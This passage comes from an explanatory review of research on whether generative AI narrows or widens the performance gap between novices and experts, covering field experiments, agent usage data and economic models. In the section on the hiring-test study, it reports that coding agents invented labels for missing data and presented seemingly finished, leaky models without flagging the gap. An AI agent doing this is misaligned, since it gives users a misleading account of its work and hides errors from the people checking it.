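| Middle fifth | 22% | +0.08 | −2.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 18% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Highest fifth | 18% | −0.28 | No clear effect |

The share of top performers' customers who returned with the same problem also rose by 0.9 percentage points. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted these workers' routine for handling several chats at once. When they used AI, top performers spent about 24% more time away in other chats and took about 9% longer to reply, mainly in the later stages, after the assistant had done its part. The 24% estimate is imprecise, and the researchers do not regard the explanation as proven.

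A company's best and worst workers may be similar, because it hired all of them for the same job. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues set out to compare people who differ more. They recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina through survey companies between September and November 2025. The less educated group had finished secondary school but completed less than half of any further degree. Everyone received an email from a fictional boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. The researchers randomly chose who could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

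Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. AI closed about three-quarters of that gap, reducing it to 0.139. Both groups improved greatly, the less educated by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated by 0.834, so less educated people with AI did considerably better than more educated people without it.

Immediately afterwards, all participants had to explain the root cause of the problem and recall details of the task without AI. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not, but still 0.200 standard deviations below the more educated people who had used AI. Some of the benefit therefore lasted at least a few minutes, but the assistant had not replaced what the more educated group had learned over years. A test straight after the task cannot show whether such benefits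 last for months.

AI thus appears to narrow performance gaps between education groups as well as within companies, and to do so with newer models too. Cruces and colleagues also cite the trial at Boston Consulting Group, where weaker consultants gained more than stronger ones on tasks that suited the AI.

### What else could explain the pattern?

Weaker workers may gain more because the assistant passes on experience to them, but there are four other possible explanations, and the studies differ in how well they rule them out.

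| Study | Strong workers had no room to improve their scores | AI did the work | Weaker workers used AI more | Regression to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ruled out for output | Unlikely to be the whole reason | Ruled out for skill | Ruled out for time in the job, unlikely for skill |
| Noy and Zhang | Possible for quality | Largely true | Unlikely to be the whole reason | Ruled out |
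| Cui and colleagues | Ruled out | Not tested | Possibly part of the reason | Ruled out for time in the job |
| Ni and colleagues | Unlikely | Unlikely | True, but probably not the whole reason | Not ruled out |
| Cruces and colleagues | Unlikely | Partly true | Unlikely | Ruled out |

**Room to improve.** A ceiling effect occurs when strong performers are already too close to the top of a scale to gain much. On a 100-mark test, an expert who scores 95 without AI can gain at most 5 marks, while a beginner who scores 50 can gain up to 50. The beginner's larger gain may then reflect the test's upper limit more than the AI's effect.

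Problems resolved per hour and pull requests have no maximum, so a ceiling on scores cannot explain the results for output in the call centre or at Microsoft. In Argentina, scores with AI remained spread out, whereas a ceiling would have bunched them near the maximum. Alibaba's best workers averaged 4.0 out of 5, which left them some room to improve. A ceiling is most plausible as an explanation for the writers in Noy and Zhang's study, because a text that already earned a 6 could rise by only one point.

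The AI's own ability can also limit how much users improve. In that experiment, people who used ChatGPT received no higher grades than unedited ChatGPT text. Someone who already wrote as well as GPT-3.5 could save time with it, but had no reason to expect a better grade. This helps explain why beginners gain most, but the effect depends on the model. A better model could also improve the work of people whose writing GPT-3.5 could not improve.

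Beginners may gain most because the AI does much of the work. If two people hand in text from the same chatbot, their work will be similar however much their abilities differ. This is largely what happened in the writing experiment. A third of the people with access to ChatGPT reported submitting its first answer unchanged. Just over half said they had edited it, but they worked on the text for only about three minutes on average after pasting it in, and longer editing did not lead to higher grades. An employer still gets a better press release sooner, but the narrower gap is not evidence that the weaker writers had improved, and it is unclear what the writers added.

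In the call centre, people did more of the work themselves. They followed only 38% of the suggestions on average, and the outages suggest that some of them learned from the assistant. Alibaba's workers used AI in about a fifth of their chats and spent as much time typing as before.

The Argentine experiment's results lie in between. People who relied heavily on AI wrote good replies even if they made little effort themselves. But on the questions they answered without AI, heavy users did much better only if they had also worked hard on the task. Effort may not be the cause, because participants chose how hard to work, and more capable people may have tried harder.

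**Differences in use.** Beginners could gain more just because they use the assistant more often, but weaker workers in the call centre followed about the same share of suggestions as stronger ones. New staff at first followed a larger share than those with over a year's service (37% against 30%), but the difference disappeared within five months. In Argentina, the assistant substantially helped both education groups, and the more educated used it somewhat better, for example by writing more detailed requests. Noy and Zhang's best writers saved as many minutes as the others, which they could hardly have done without using ChatGPT.

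At Microsoft, 82% of the more recent hires eventually tried Copilot, compared with 72% of longer-serving staff. If Copilot had helped every user equally, this gap in adoption would have made the average gain among recent hires only about 13% larger than among longer-serving staff. The trials are too imprecise to show how much of the actual difference in gains is due to adoption.

Use differed far more at Alibaba, where the lowest fifth of workers used AI about twice as often as the highest. But even relative to how often workers used AI, chats got shorter in the lowest fifth, while those in the top two fifths did not clearly get shorter. More frequent use is probably only part of the reason.

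**Regression to the mean** is the statistical name for the recovery that follows an unlucky month and the slide that follows a lucky one. It distorts the comparison whenever researchers sort people by an earlier result and then measure how much each group improves.

Noy and Zhang's experiment shows how large the effect can be. The correlation between writers' grades on the first and second tasks was 0.41 in the group without ChatGPT and 0.14 in the group with it. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first grade predicts the second perfectly, and 0 that it does not predict it at all. The table gives a rough calculation from these figures for two imaginary writers, in standard deviations from the average without AI, assuming that grades were equally spread out in both groups and on both tasks.

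| | Weak writer | Strong writer |
|---|---|---|
| First task, without AI | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Second task, without AI | −0.41 | +0.41 |
| Second task, with AI | +0.31 | +0.59 |
| Effect of AI on the second task | +0.72 | +0.18 |

The weak writer improves by 0.59 without any help. The strong writer's grade falls from 1.00 to 0.59 with AI, but that is still 0.18 higher than it would have been without AI. Only a comparison with similar writers who had no AI reveals this benefit. The same comparison confirms that weaker writers gained more from AI.

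Time in the job and education do not vary by luck, so regression to the mean cannot explain why new call centre staff or less educated Argentines gained more. It could more easily affect the call centre's results by skill, because the researchers sorted workers by earlier performance. To check, they plotted the output of the weakest, middle and strongest thirds over time. Output rose in all three, whereas regression to the mean would have lowered the output of the strongest third.

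The Alibaba results for each fifth of workers are less reliable than the small average gains, which are sound because workers were given AI at random. Ni and colleagues sorted workers into fifths by the same earlier ratings they used as the baseline for measuring change. The terms they list for their analysis account for daily changes shared by all workers, but not for separate changes over time in each fifth. The lowest fifth's natural recovery could therefore be mistaken for an effect of AI. The estimates closely match the simple before-and-after changes. In the lowest fifth, ratings rose by 0.80 points after workers got AI, and the estimated effect is 0.81.

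Luck could easily have played a large part, because only about 15% of customers leave a rating, and each worker had only about 37 ratings before the experiment. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.8, so chance alone would typically put a worker's average off by about 0.3 points (1.8 divided by the square root of 37). The top fifth's ratings fell by roughly that amount. The figures for actual use are also hard to believe. They imply that a worker in the lowest fifth who went from never using AI to using it in every chat would gain 2.1 points on a five-point scale, although the tool only drafts the opening messages.

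The increase in returning customers among the top fifth is harder to dismiss, because the researchers did not sort workers by that measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found slightly lower quality among the best call centre workers. AI may therefore do some harm to the best workers' performance, but the Alibaba ratings probably exaggerate both that harm and the gains among the weakest workers.

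## When do people who know the subject gain more?

In 2023, Boston Consulting Group, which hires about 1% of its applicants, tested what its consultants could do with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. GPT-4 greatly improved their work on one assignment. On another, it led many of them to a wrong answer, although most consultants without AI found the right one. Knowledge of the subject may be especially valuable on assignments like the second, where someone has to notice that a fluent answer is wrong.

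### Two assignments at one consulting firm

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 758 early-career BCG consultants. Everyone first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to continue without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on writing prompts. The consultants had good reason to try, because the best performers could expect credit in their bonuses.

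About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. This assignment had 18 parts, including listing ten ideas, dividing customers into groups and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 could do such work well when given simple requests.

The other half advised the head of an imaginary company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers and BCG designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the instructions and the data. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the conclusion. Suppose one brand's sales have grown fastest, but a manager mentions in an interview that most of the growth came from a single order.

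| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and short course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: average quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: share of the 18 parts finished | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brands: share of correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brands: how coherent and persuasive the advice was (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brands: average time in minutes | 38 | 31 | 26 |

Consultants with AI had a success rate on the brand case 19 percentage points lower than those without it, not 19% lower as the paper's abstract states. That is a fall of about 23% from the 84.5% success rate without AI. The share of wrong answers more than doubled, from about 16% to 35%.

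The short course improved consultants' work on the shoe task but seems to have worsened their work on the brand case, though the difference between the two AI groups on that case could be chance. Those who had taken the course spent the least time on the case. They may have learned to use GPT-4 more effectively but not when to doubt its answers.

AI also made wrong advice harder to recognise. Graders who did not know the correct answer scored the advice for coherence, and they gave wrong answers written with AI roughly 7 out of 10 and right answers written without AI about 6. A manager who judged the advice by how well it was argued could easily have preferred the wrong brand.

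Weaker consultants seem to have gained most on the shoe assignment. According to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, the half who had done worse on the first task improved by 31% with AI, and the other half by 11%. These percentages appear to compare each half's performance on the shoe assignment with its own performance on the first task. If so, regression to the mean would exaggerate the weaker half's gain. The first task was a poor guide to later performance, since under the same conditions, each extra point on it went with only about 0.17 more points on the shoe assignment.

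AI also did not bring the consultants' scores closer together overall. Their standard deviation was 0.45 points without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4, and 0.52 with GPT-4 and the course. The shoe assignment clearly shows that AI helped, but it is weaker evidence of levelling than the two percentages suggest.

### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between these assignments the jagged frontier, an uneven limit of AI ability. Tasks that look equally hard to people can fall on different sides of it. In 2023, for instance, language models were good at producing ideas but could fail at basic arithmetic. One project can contain tasks from both sides, and AI's answers are just as fluent when they are wrong.

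The frontier moves with each new model, so we cannot use the brand case to identify which tasks AI assistants fail at in late 2026. It was also the only assignment beyond the frontier, and the researchers chose it for that reason, so the 19-point loss does not measure how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. But AI's abilities are still uneven, as the mixed results of OpenAI's agents in 2026 show.

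The brand case also shows that ability alone does not protect people from bad AI output. GPT-4 was assigned at random, so about 84% of the consultants who had it could presumably have solved the case without it. At least one in five or so therefore gave a wrong answer that they would have got right on their own, even though they had the interviews in front of them.

Consultants with a year or less at BCG were about 12 percentage points less likely to get the case right than longer-serving colleagues. But this figure combines people with and without AI, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 misled newcomers more often. An experiment with small business owners provides better evidence that AI can help strong performers and harm weak ones.

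### Business advice in Kenya

In 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs who ran small businesses such as farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés for *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2026). The researchers randomly gave 322 of them an assistant on WhatsApp, built on GPT-4. It answered each question with several numbered suggestions, and an owner could type a number to learn more about one. The other 318 owners received business training guides from the International Labour Organization, which they apparently did not use.

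The owners reported their revenue and profit three times before the assistant was introduced and four times in the roughly two and a half months afterwards. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. But results moved in opposite directions for businesses above and below the median of earlier performance.

| Earlier performance | Estimated effect of AI | How often chance alone would produce an effect this large |
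|---|---|---|
| Below the median | Nearly 10% worse | Less than 1% of the time |
| Above the median | Over 15% better | About 7% of the time |

The harm to weaker businesses is therefore better established than the benefit to stronger ones. The difference between the two halves is unlikely to be due to chance, and the comparison group rules out regression to the mean as an explanation.

Owners in both halves asked similar questions and received similar answers, but they differed in which suggestions they carried out. The HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most* explains that weaker owners more often chose generic measures, such as lower prices or more advertising, while stronger owners more often chose measures that suited their own business. One stronger owner used the assistant to plan for power cuts, and another added gaming accessories to an internet café.

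A discount can be expensive. The average business in the experiment took in about 41,000 Kenyan shillings a month and kept about 19,500 as profit. If it cut its prices by 10% and sold no more than before, it would lose about 4,100 shillings of revenue while its costs stayed the same, so its profit would fall by about 21%. Whether a discount attracts enough customers to make up for this depends on the street, the season and the competition, and the owner has more information about these than GPT-4 does.

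Two of the published conversations show how differently owners can use the same kind of advice. A milk seller from the weaker half asked what else to sell, and the assistant suggested other dairy products. The seller tried yogurt, which customers did not like, and came back for more ideas. The owner of a fast food stall from the stronger half objected to the assistant's first suggestions, saying that unusual dishes would cost more to make and might scare away customers on low incomes. The assistant then proposed cheap local ingredients and smaller portions. Two conversations are too few to generalize from, but the stall owner got more useful advice by supplying a fact that the assistant lacked.

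Otis and colleagues suggest that this kind of choice was less important in many earlier experiments. Most of the replies suggested to a call centre worker are good, so following them usually helps. Business advice varies much more in quality, so the result depends on which parts the user picks. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, call the work of separating usable from unusable AI output the "judgement burden". It is heaviest for people who know little about the subject, because checking the output requires that knowledge.

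Earlier profit is an imperfect measure of knowledge, though. A struggling owner may understand the business well but have a bad location or too little money to try anything except a discount. The experiment shows that AI harmed weaker businesses, and the owners' choices make poor judgement a likely reason. But judgement was not randomly assigned, so the experiment cannot confirm that it was the cause.

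### Knowledge of the subject or skill with AI?

David Holtz, one of the researchers in Kenya, told Columbia Business School that people need "expertise as a complement to AI access", meaning knowledge that helps them use the advice. An experiment with students suggests that skill with AI itself may matter more.

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how large language models work. They randomly assigned the students to use either only the free version of ChatGPT or textbooks, videos, classmates and anything else except language models. The students took an exam before and after.

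Students with ChatGPT earned 56% of the points on the final exam, while those without it earned 48%. Neither university grades nor earlier knowledge of the subject clearly predicted who benefited more from ChatGPT. The students who benefited more had greater "AI interaction competence", which Anand and Idan define as the ability to write precise requests, filter and check the answers, and improve them step by step. Beginners with this skill gained a lot, much more than beginners without it.

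This result seems to contradict the one from Kenya, but three features of the study make it less secure than it looks:

- Anand and Idan describe their measure inconsistently. They list AI interaction competence among the things that students rated in themselves, but later explain that they inferred it from behaviour. Self-ratings might capture confidence as much as skill.
- Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, but only nine of those who had it. This could bias the comparison in either direction, depending on who left.
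- With only about 150 students left, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of earlier knowledge. Failing to find an effect is not the same as showing that there is none.

The two kinds of skill also overlap. Checking an answer requires some knowledge of the subject, and students with more AI interaction competence did better on the first exam, which tested their knowledge without AI. Anand and Idan note that students with very little prior knowledge did not seem to gain any extra advantage from ChatGPT. They suspect that complete beginners don't know what to ask and can't tell when an explanation is incomplete.

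A second part of the experiment supports this suspicion. Some beginners with ChatGPT received a map of the main topics and the order to study them in. They scored 45% on average, compared with 38% for beginners without the map, and their scores were less spread out. Those with little AI interaction competence seemed to benefit most. These results are only borderline statistically significant, but they suggest that an outline can partly make up for a lack of skill with AI. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

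Familiarity with AI was no clear advantage in Kenya either, where Otis and colleagues found no reliable difference in the assistant's effect between owners who already used ChatGPT every week and those who didn't. Frequent use is a crude measure of skill, because people can use a system every day without learning to check its answers. Along with BCG's short course, this result suggests that practice in getting answers from AI does not reliably teach people to judge them.

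### Expertise in 400,000 sessions with an agent

The consultants, shop owners and students all used assistants. With an agent, the user's knowledge could matter less, because the agent handles the technical details, or more, because a vague instruction sets off a long series of actions.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines this using about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's agent for programming and other computer work. About 235,000 people ran these sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect their privacy, an AI model read and classified the sessions.

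The model rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent more often than it corrected them. The rating is meant to capture expertise in the task, so an accountant who has never programmed in Python can count as an expert if she tells the agent exactly which accounting rules the program must follow and catches the case it handles wrongly.

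The company also used the model to judge whether users had achieved their goals. For "verified success", its strictest measure, a session also needed at least one piece of hard evidence, such as the program passing its tests, the user saving the finished code to the project, or the user confirming that it worked.

In a typical session, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. The agent made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. This division helps explain how someone who cannot program can still direct a programming agent. An accountant, for example, can specify which payments must match and leave Claude Code to work out how the program compares them.

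Experts also got more work out of each prompt. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this difference comes from the kinds of tasks experts take on. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation and other factors, Anthropic found that each step up the expertise scale came with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to roughly 40% more actions and 60% more output.

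However, the agent's runs were longest, at about 16 actions per prompt, when it made most of the planning decisions itself, so more actions don't necessarily mean that the user directed it well. The results of the sessions are more informative than the number of actions.

| Result | Novices | Users with more expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% from intermediate up |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% from intermediate up |
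| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% among experts |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% from intermediate up |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% at all other levels |

"Trouble" means clear evidence that something went wrong, such as a failed test or a frustrated user. The company counts a troubled session as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. The percentages are adjusted to compare sessions from the same month with the same type, value and subject of work and the same broad kind of user.

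Intermediate users achieve verified success at least 13 percentage points more often than novices, but experts achieve it at most five points more often than intermediate users. A working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit, with years of further specialisation adding little. The accountant would need to understand the accounts well enough to say what the program must do, but would not have to be the best accountant in the firm.

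A person's occupation made little difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%. With partial success included, the figures are 89% and 88%. Managers had the highest rate of verified success. They may be good at directing an agent because they are used to directing people, but Anthropic notes that they may also just be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for.

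### How much can the Claude Code figures tell us?

These figures don't measure how much anyone gained from AI, because nobody did the same tasks without it. Experts would presumably have succeeded more often than novices anyway. Suppose a novice working alone would have succeeded 2% of the time and an expert 30%. With success rates of 15% and 33% using the agent, the novice would have gained 13 percentage points and the expert only three. If the expert would have succeeded only 10% of the time alone, the expert would have gained 23 points. The study shows that knowledgeable users get better results from the agent, but not whether the agent narrows or widens the gap between experts and novices.

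Another weakness is that a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and the two may be hard to separate. When a session goes well, the user has clear requests to make and the agent rarely needs to correct them, so the user may look more expert because of the success. Experienced programmers are also more likely to run tests and save their work in the way that counts as hard evidence of success, while a novice who gets an equally good program may leave no such evidence.

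Independent records confirm some of the classifications. For example, the code had changed in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or changing code. This supports the labels for what people were doing, but it doesn't show how much they knew. The company could have tested their knowledge more firmly by giving them a short exam on the subject before they began.

Expertise was not randomly assigned, either. People with more expertise may choose clearer tasks, work on better organised projects or be more willing to persist. The adjustments account for some of these differences but cannot account for those that don't show up in a transcript.

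The small gap between intermediate users and experts is uncertain for similar reasons. If experts choose harder problems than the estimated task values reflect, the figures understate the benefit of mastery. If the model often confuses the two groups, their results will also look more alike than they are. The company's phrase "competence, not mastery" is a plausible summary of who finishes a session successfully. But the benefits of deep expertise may appear only later, when a program has to handle an unusual case or another team has to maintain it. The data end with the session, so they do not cover whether anyone used the code.

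Finally, the company was studying its own product, and the finding that people in almost any job can use it well is good for business. It also published several less flattering results, including the low rates of strict success, and it calls its findings preliminary. Even so, its conclusion would be more convincing if researchers with no stake in the product had reached it too.

### How experienced programmers use agents

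Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied a different product, the agent in the code editor Cursor. The study compared 24 organisations that had the product with eight that didn't, according to the RDEL newsletter's summary, *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* After the agent became the default way to generate code, the first group added 39% more finished pieces of code to their projects each week. The share of code they later withdrew did not change significantly.

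Even among programmers with similar roles and seniority, those with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate. With the older kind of assistant, which completes a line as the programmer types, less experienced programmers were more likely to accept suggestions. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, reports that experienced programmers were also more likely to begin by asking the agent for a plan or an explanation instead of code.

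Good planning could explain the higher acceptance rate, because a programmer who first decides how a feature should work is likely to receive code that fits. But people also accept more code when they check less of it, so acceptance doesn't directly measure benefit. The 39% is also an average for whole organisations, so it doesn't show whether experienced staff gained more than beginners.

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers at work and surveyed 99 others for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. In "vibe coding", someone describes a program and accepts what the AI writes without examining it closely. These professionals instead planned the work and supervised the agent. Their habits fit the pattern in the Cursor data, but because the study included only experienced developers, it cannot show how much their experience helped.

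### Finished work with a hidden error

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the finished work in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They watched 20 professionals at a large technology company, including designers and data scientists, think aloud as they used the same agent on the same problem from a real hiring test. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, but the data did not record who had left.

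An agent that simply follows the instructions tends to hide this gap by inventing a rule for who counts as having left, then predicting the result from the same information. Suppose it decides that employees who attend few meetings are the ones who leave. A model that predicts departures from meeting attendance will then look almost perfect, but only because it repeats the agent's assumption. Specialists call this label leakage.

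The researchers divided participants into novices and experts based on self-rated experience and skill in data science. They graded the work for completeness and for validity, meaning whether the analysis was sound. Afterwards, they asked participants to explain what they had built.

| | Novices (12) | Experts (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole analysis and produced example results | 6 people | 2 people |
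| Average validity | 50% | 59% |
| Average understanding | 22% | 51% |
| Models with the hidden error | 7 of 9 | 4 of 6 |

Novices finished more analyses with the agent than experts did, but experts did somewhat better on validity and much better on understanding. Experts more often explored the data first, divided the problem into steps and questioned the agent's choices, which left them less time to finish. The hiring test would normally have allowed several days, so the short time limit probably exaggerated how much this caution keeps experts from finishing.

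A designer who knew little about data science sent the agent only two prompts, one asking for a plan to meet the brief and the other asking whether the result met all the requirements. The analysis was complete, but the designer could not explain any of it. A system that checks transcripts for visible signs of success, like the one in the Claude Code study, might well have counted this session as a success.

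Eleven of the 15 people who built a model made the hidden error, and none of the eleven noticed. The only two participants who recognised the problem or deliberately avoided it were data scientists. The groups were so small that the differences between them are only suggestive, and the researchers present them as hypotheses for larger studies. No one did the main task without AI, so the study cannot show who gained more from using it.

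The study does show how experts can lose their advantage. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding, and those who did worst had left most of the work to the agent. One gave the whole job to several agents at once, did not look at their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before he could review the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," he said. His knowledge might have helped him find the error if he had looked for it. Three years earlier, the BCG consultants who accepted GPT-4's choice of brand had made much the same mistake, although they had the interviews to check it against.

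## What decides whether AI narrows or widens the gap?

The call-centre assistant helped the weakest workers most, while the business adviser in Kenya seems to have helped strong owners and harmed weak ones. Both systems gave advice by chat and ran on OpenAI models. The main difference may be how much they left to the user.

Using AI for a task can require the user to describe what they want, notice mistakes in the result, and fix them. For example, a landlord who asks an AI system to draft a rental contract has to tell it what she wants, including details she may not think to mention, such as the tenant's dog. If the draft sets a deposit larger than the law allows, she has to notice the mistake and correct it.

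Knowledge of the subject can help with all three, but some tasks require much less than others. In the call centre, the assistant could read the customer's messages, so workers had little to state and few errors to notice. The Kenyan owners had to state much more and notice many more errors, and novices using Claude Code often failed at repair. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also concludes that a task's clarity matters as well as its complexity. In one experiment it describes, ChatGPT slightly increased inequality on the more ambiguous task.

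### Which part of the job does the machine take over?

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) examines a similar question about whole occupations, most of which combine harder and easier tasks. If a machine takes over the harder tasks, less qualified people can do the job, so more of them enter it and wages fall. If it takes over the easier tasks, only the expert work remains, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more.

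Computers did both to two similar groups of American office workers between 1980 and 2018.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that computers mostly took over | Easier ones, such as basic bookkeeping | Harder ones, such as checking prices against a government minimum |
| Tasks that remained | Solving problems and making decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing goods |
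| Number of workers | Fell from 1.62 to 1.11 million | Rose from 0.54 to 1.48 million |
| Typical hourly wage, adjusted for inflation | Rose from $13.07 to $18.17 | Fell from $14.30 to $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and estimated how expert each task was from its wording, since descriptions of specialised tasks tend to use rare words from one field. The data end before ChatGPT's release, and many other things changed over those four decades. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because employers needed only so much bookkeeping.

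The theory explains why calling AI "just a tool" doesn't settle much. In a 2024 lecture, *Expertise, Artificial Intelligence, and the Work of the Future*, Autor contrasted two tools: the stethoscope, which makes a doctor's knowledge more valuable, and the navigation app Waze, which lets any driver compete with a London cabbie who has memorised the streets. Neil Thompson told MIT Sloan that satellite navigation had brought lower wages and many more taxi drivers.

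### Judgement as a complement to AI

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb divide decisions into prediction and judgement. An AI system might predict how likely a mole is to be cancerous, but someone still has to judge how much worse it would be to miss a cancer than to remove a harmless mole. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), they argue that better predictions make this judgement more valuable, as long as the judgement isn't too difficult.

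*Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025) applies the idea to the call centre. The centre's best workers stood out mainly because they could predict which reply would solve a customer's problem, and AI learned to do that about as well. Where the best people stand out for their judgement instead, AI should widen the gap.

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025) presents a formal model that distinguishes three abilities. Implementation skill is the ability to carry out an improvement, opportunity judgement is the ability to see that one is possible, and payoff judgement is the ability to act well on the result. A cognitive tool, such as design software or a chatbot, replaces some implementation skill. In the version of the model used to study inequality, the tool's boost to each improvement is the tool's quality divided by the worker's skill, so a worker with half the skill gets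 twice the boost.

Opportunity judgement, by contrast, widens the gap. Suppose a designer has a 50% chance of spotting a first improvement, the same chance of spotting another after each one, and stops when she sees nothing more to improve. She will make one improvement on average. A designer with a 75% chance each time will average three. If the tool adds the same value to every improvement, the second designer gains three times as much from it.

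Agrawal and colleagues conclude that inequality may first fall, as the AI tool makes up for differences in skill, and later rise, as differences in judgement matter more. The fall is better supported than the rise. In their equations, inequality eventually rises even when everyone has the same judgement, because the tool helps unskilled workers so much that they overtake skilled ones. Their argument about judgement is clearest when everyone has equal skill, because a better tool then widens the gap from the start.

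Few experiments measure skill and judgement separately. Agrawal and colleagues cite one by Roldán-Monés, who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen students in a debating competition. Weaker debaters made their arguments clearer, while stronger ones became more credible and better at refuting their opponents. This fits the theory if clarity is mostly implementation and refutation is mostly judgement, but the experiment did not test that assumption.

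"Judgement" is also ambiguous. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that people use the word both for deciding what to aim for and for checking whether the output is good. The landlord may know exactly what kind of tenant she wants and still miss the unlawful deposit.

### AI as an adviser or a co-worker

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) focuses on whether AI only gives advice or also does the work. In its model, less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable colleagues. A person's knowledge is the share of problems they can solve alone.

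A simplified example shows why the difference matters. Suppose an AI system can solve 50% of problems, and helping it with a problem takes an expert half as long as solving one from the start. Four AI agents working on one problem each would get stuck on two. The expert could help with both in the time it takes to solve one problem alone, so the agents would solve all four instead of two.

| Share of problems the person can solve | Solved alone | Solved with AI as adviser | Extra problems solved by helping four AI agents |
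|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.8 |

The adviser helps only the least knowledgeable person. With the agents, the most knowledgeable person solves 1.8 additional problems in the time it would take to solve 0.95 alone. The person in the middle does better working alone than with the agents.

Ide and Talamàs extend this reasoning to a whole economy, where wages adjust and people change roles. They find that AI advisers tend to benefit the least knowledgeable people most, while AI co-workers mainly benefit the most knowledgeable but lead to higher total output. A weak AI co-worker harms the least knowledgeable because it competes with them for routine work. A strong one can benefit them too because it also gives cheap advice, but people whose knowledge matches the AI's are always worse off.

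This fits much of the evidence, because most of the studies in which beginners gained the most were tests of assistants. But the model makes supervision look easier than it is, because its agents always recognise when they can't solve a problem and ask for help. In the experiment with the hiring test, agents invented the missing data and presented a finished result, so an expert couldn't help unless someone noticed the problem.

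### A model of stating, noticing and repairing

The illustrative model below brings the three demands together. It has four numbers, each between 0 and 1:

- *q* is the chance that the user specifies the task well.
- *a* is the AI's reliability, meaning the chance that it succeeds at a well-specified task.
- *d* is the chance that the user notices a failure.
- *s* is the chance that the user succeeds without AI, and also the chance of repairing a failure once the user has noticed it.

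A user succeeds with AI if they specify the task well and the AI gets it right, which has a chance of *qa*. If that fails, they can still succeed by noticing the failure and repairing it. The total chance of success is therefore *qa* + (1 − *qa*)*ds*. The model assumes that users always keep correct AI output.

The table applies the formula to three invented cases.

| Case | User | *q* | *a* | *d* | Success alone (*s*) | Success with AI |
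|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bounded task, reliable AI | Beginner | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.908 |
| | Expert | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.972 |
| 2. Bounded task, unreliable AI | Beginner | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.356 |
| | Expert | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.804 |
| 3. Open project | Beginner | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.24 |
| | Expert | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | about 0.765 |

In the first case, the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.064. Anyone can state the task and the AI is usually right, so the expert's ability to notice and fix errors matters only in the tenth of attempts where the AI is wrong. The call centre resembles this case.

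In the second case, both users do worse than they would alone. The expert misses a fifth of the AI's failures, mostly on tasks she would have got right herself. The same thing happened to the consultants who chose the wrong brand. The gap also narrows slightly, from 0.5 to 0.448, so it can narrow without anyone benefiting.

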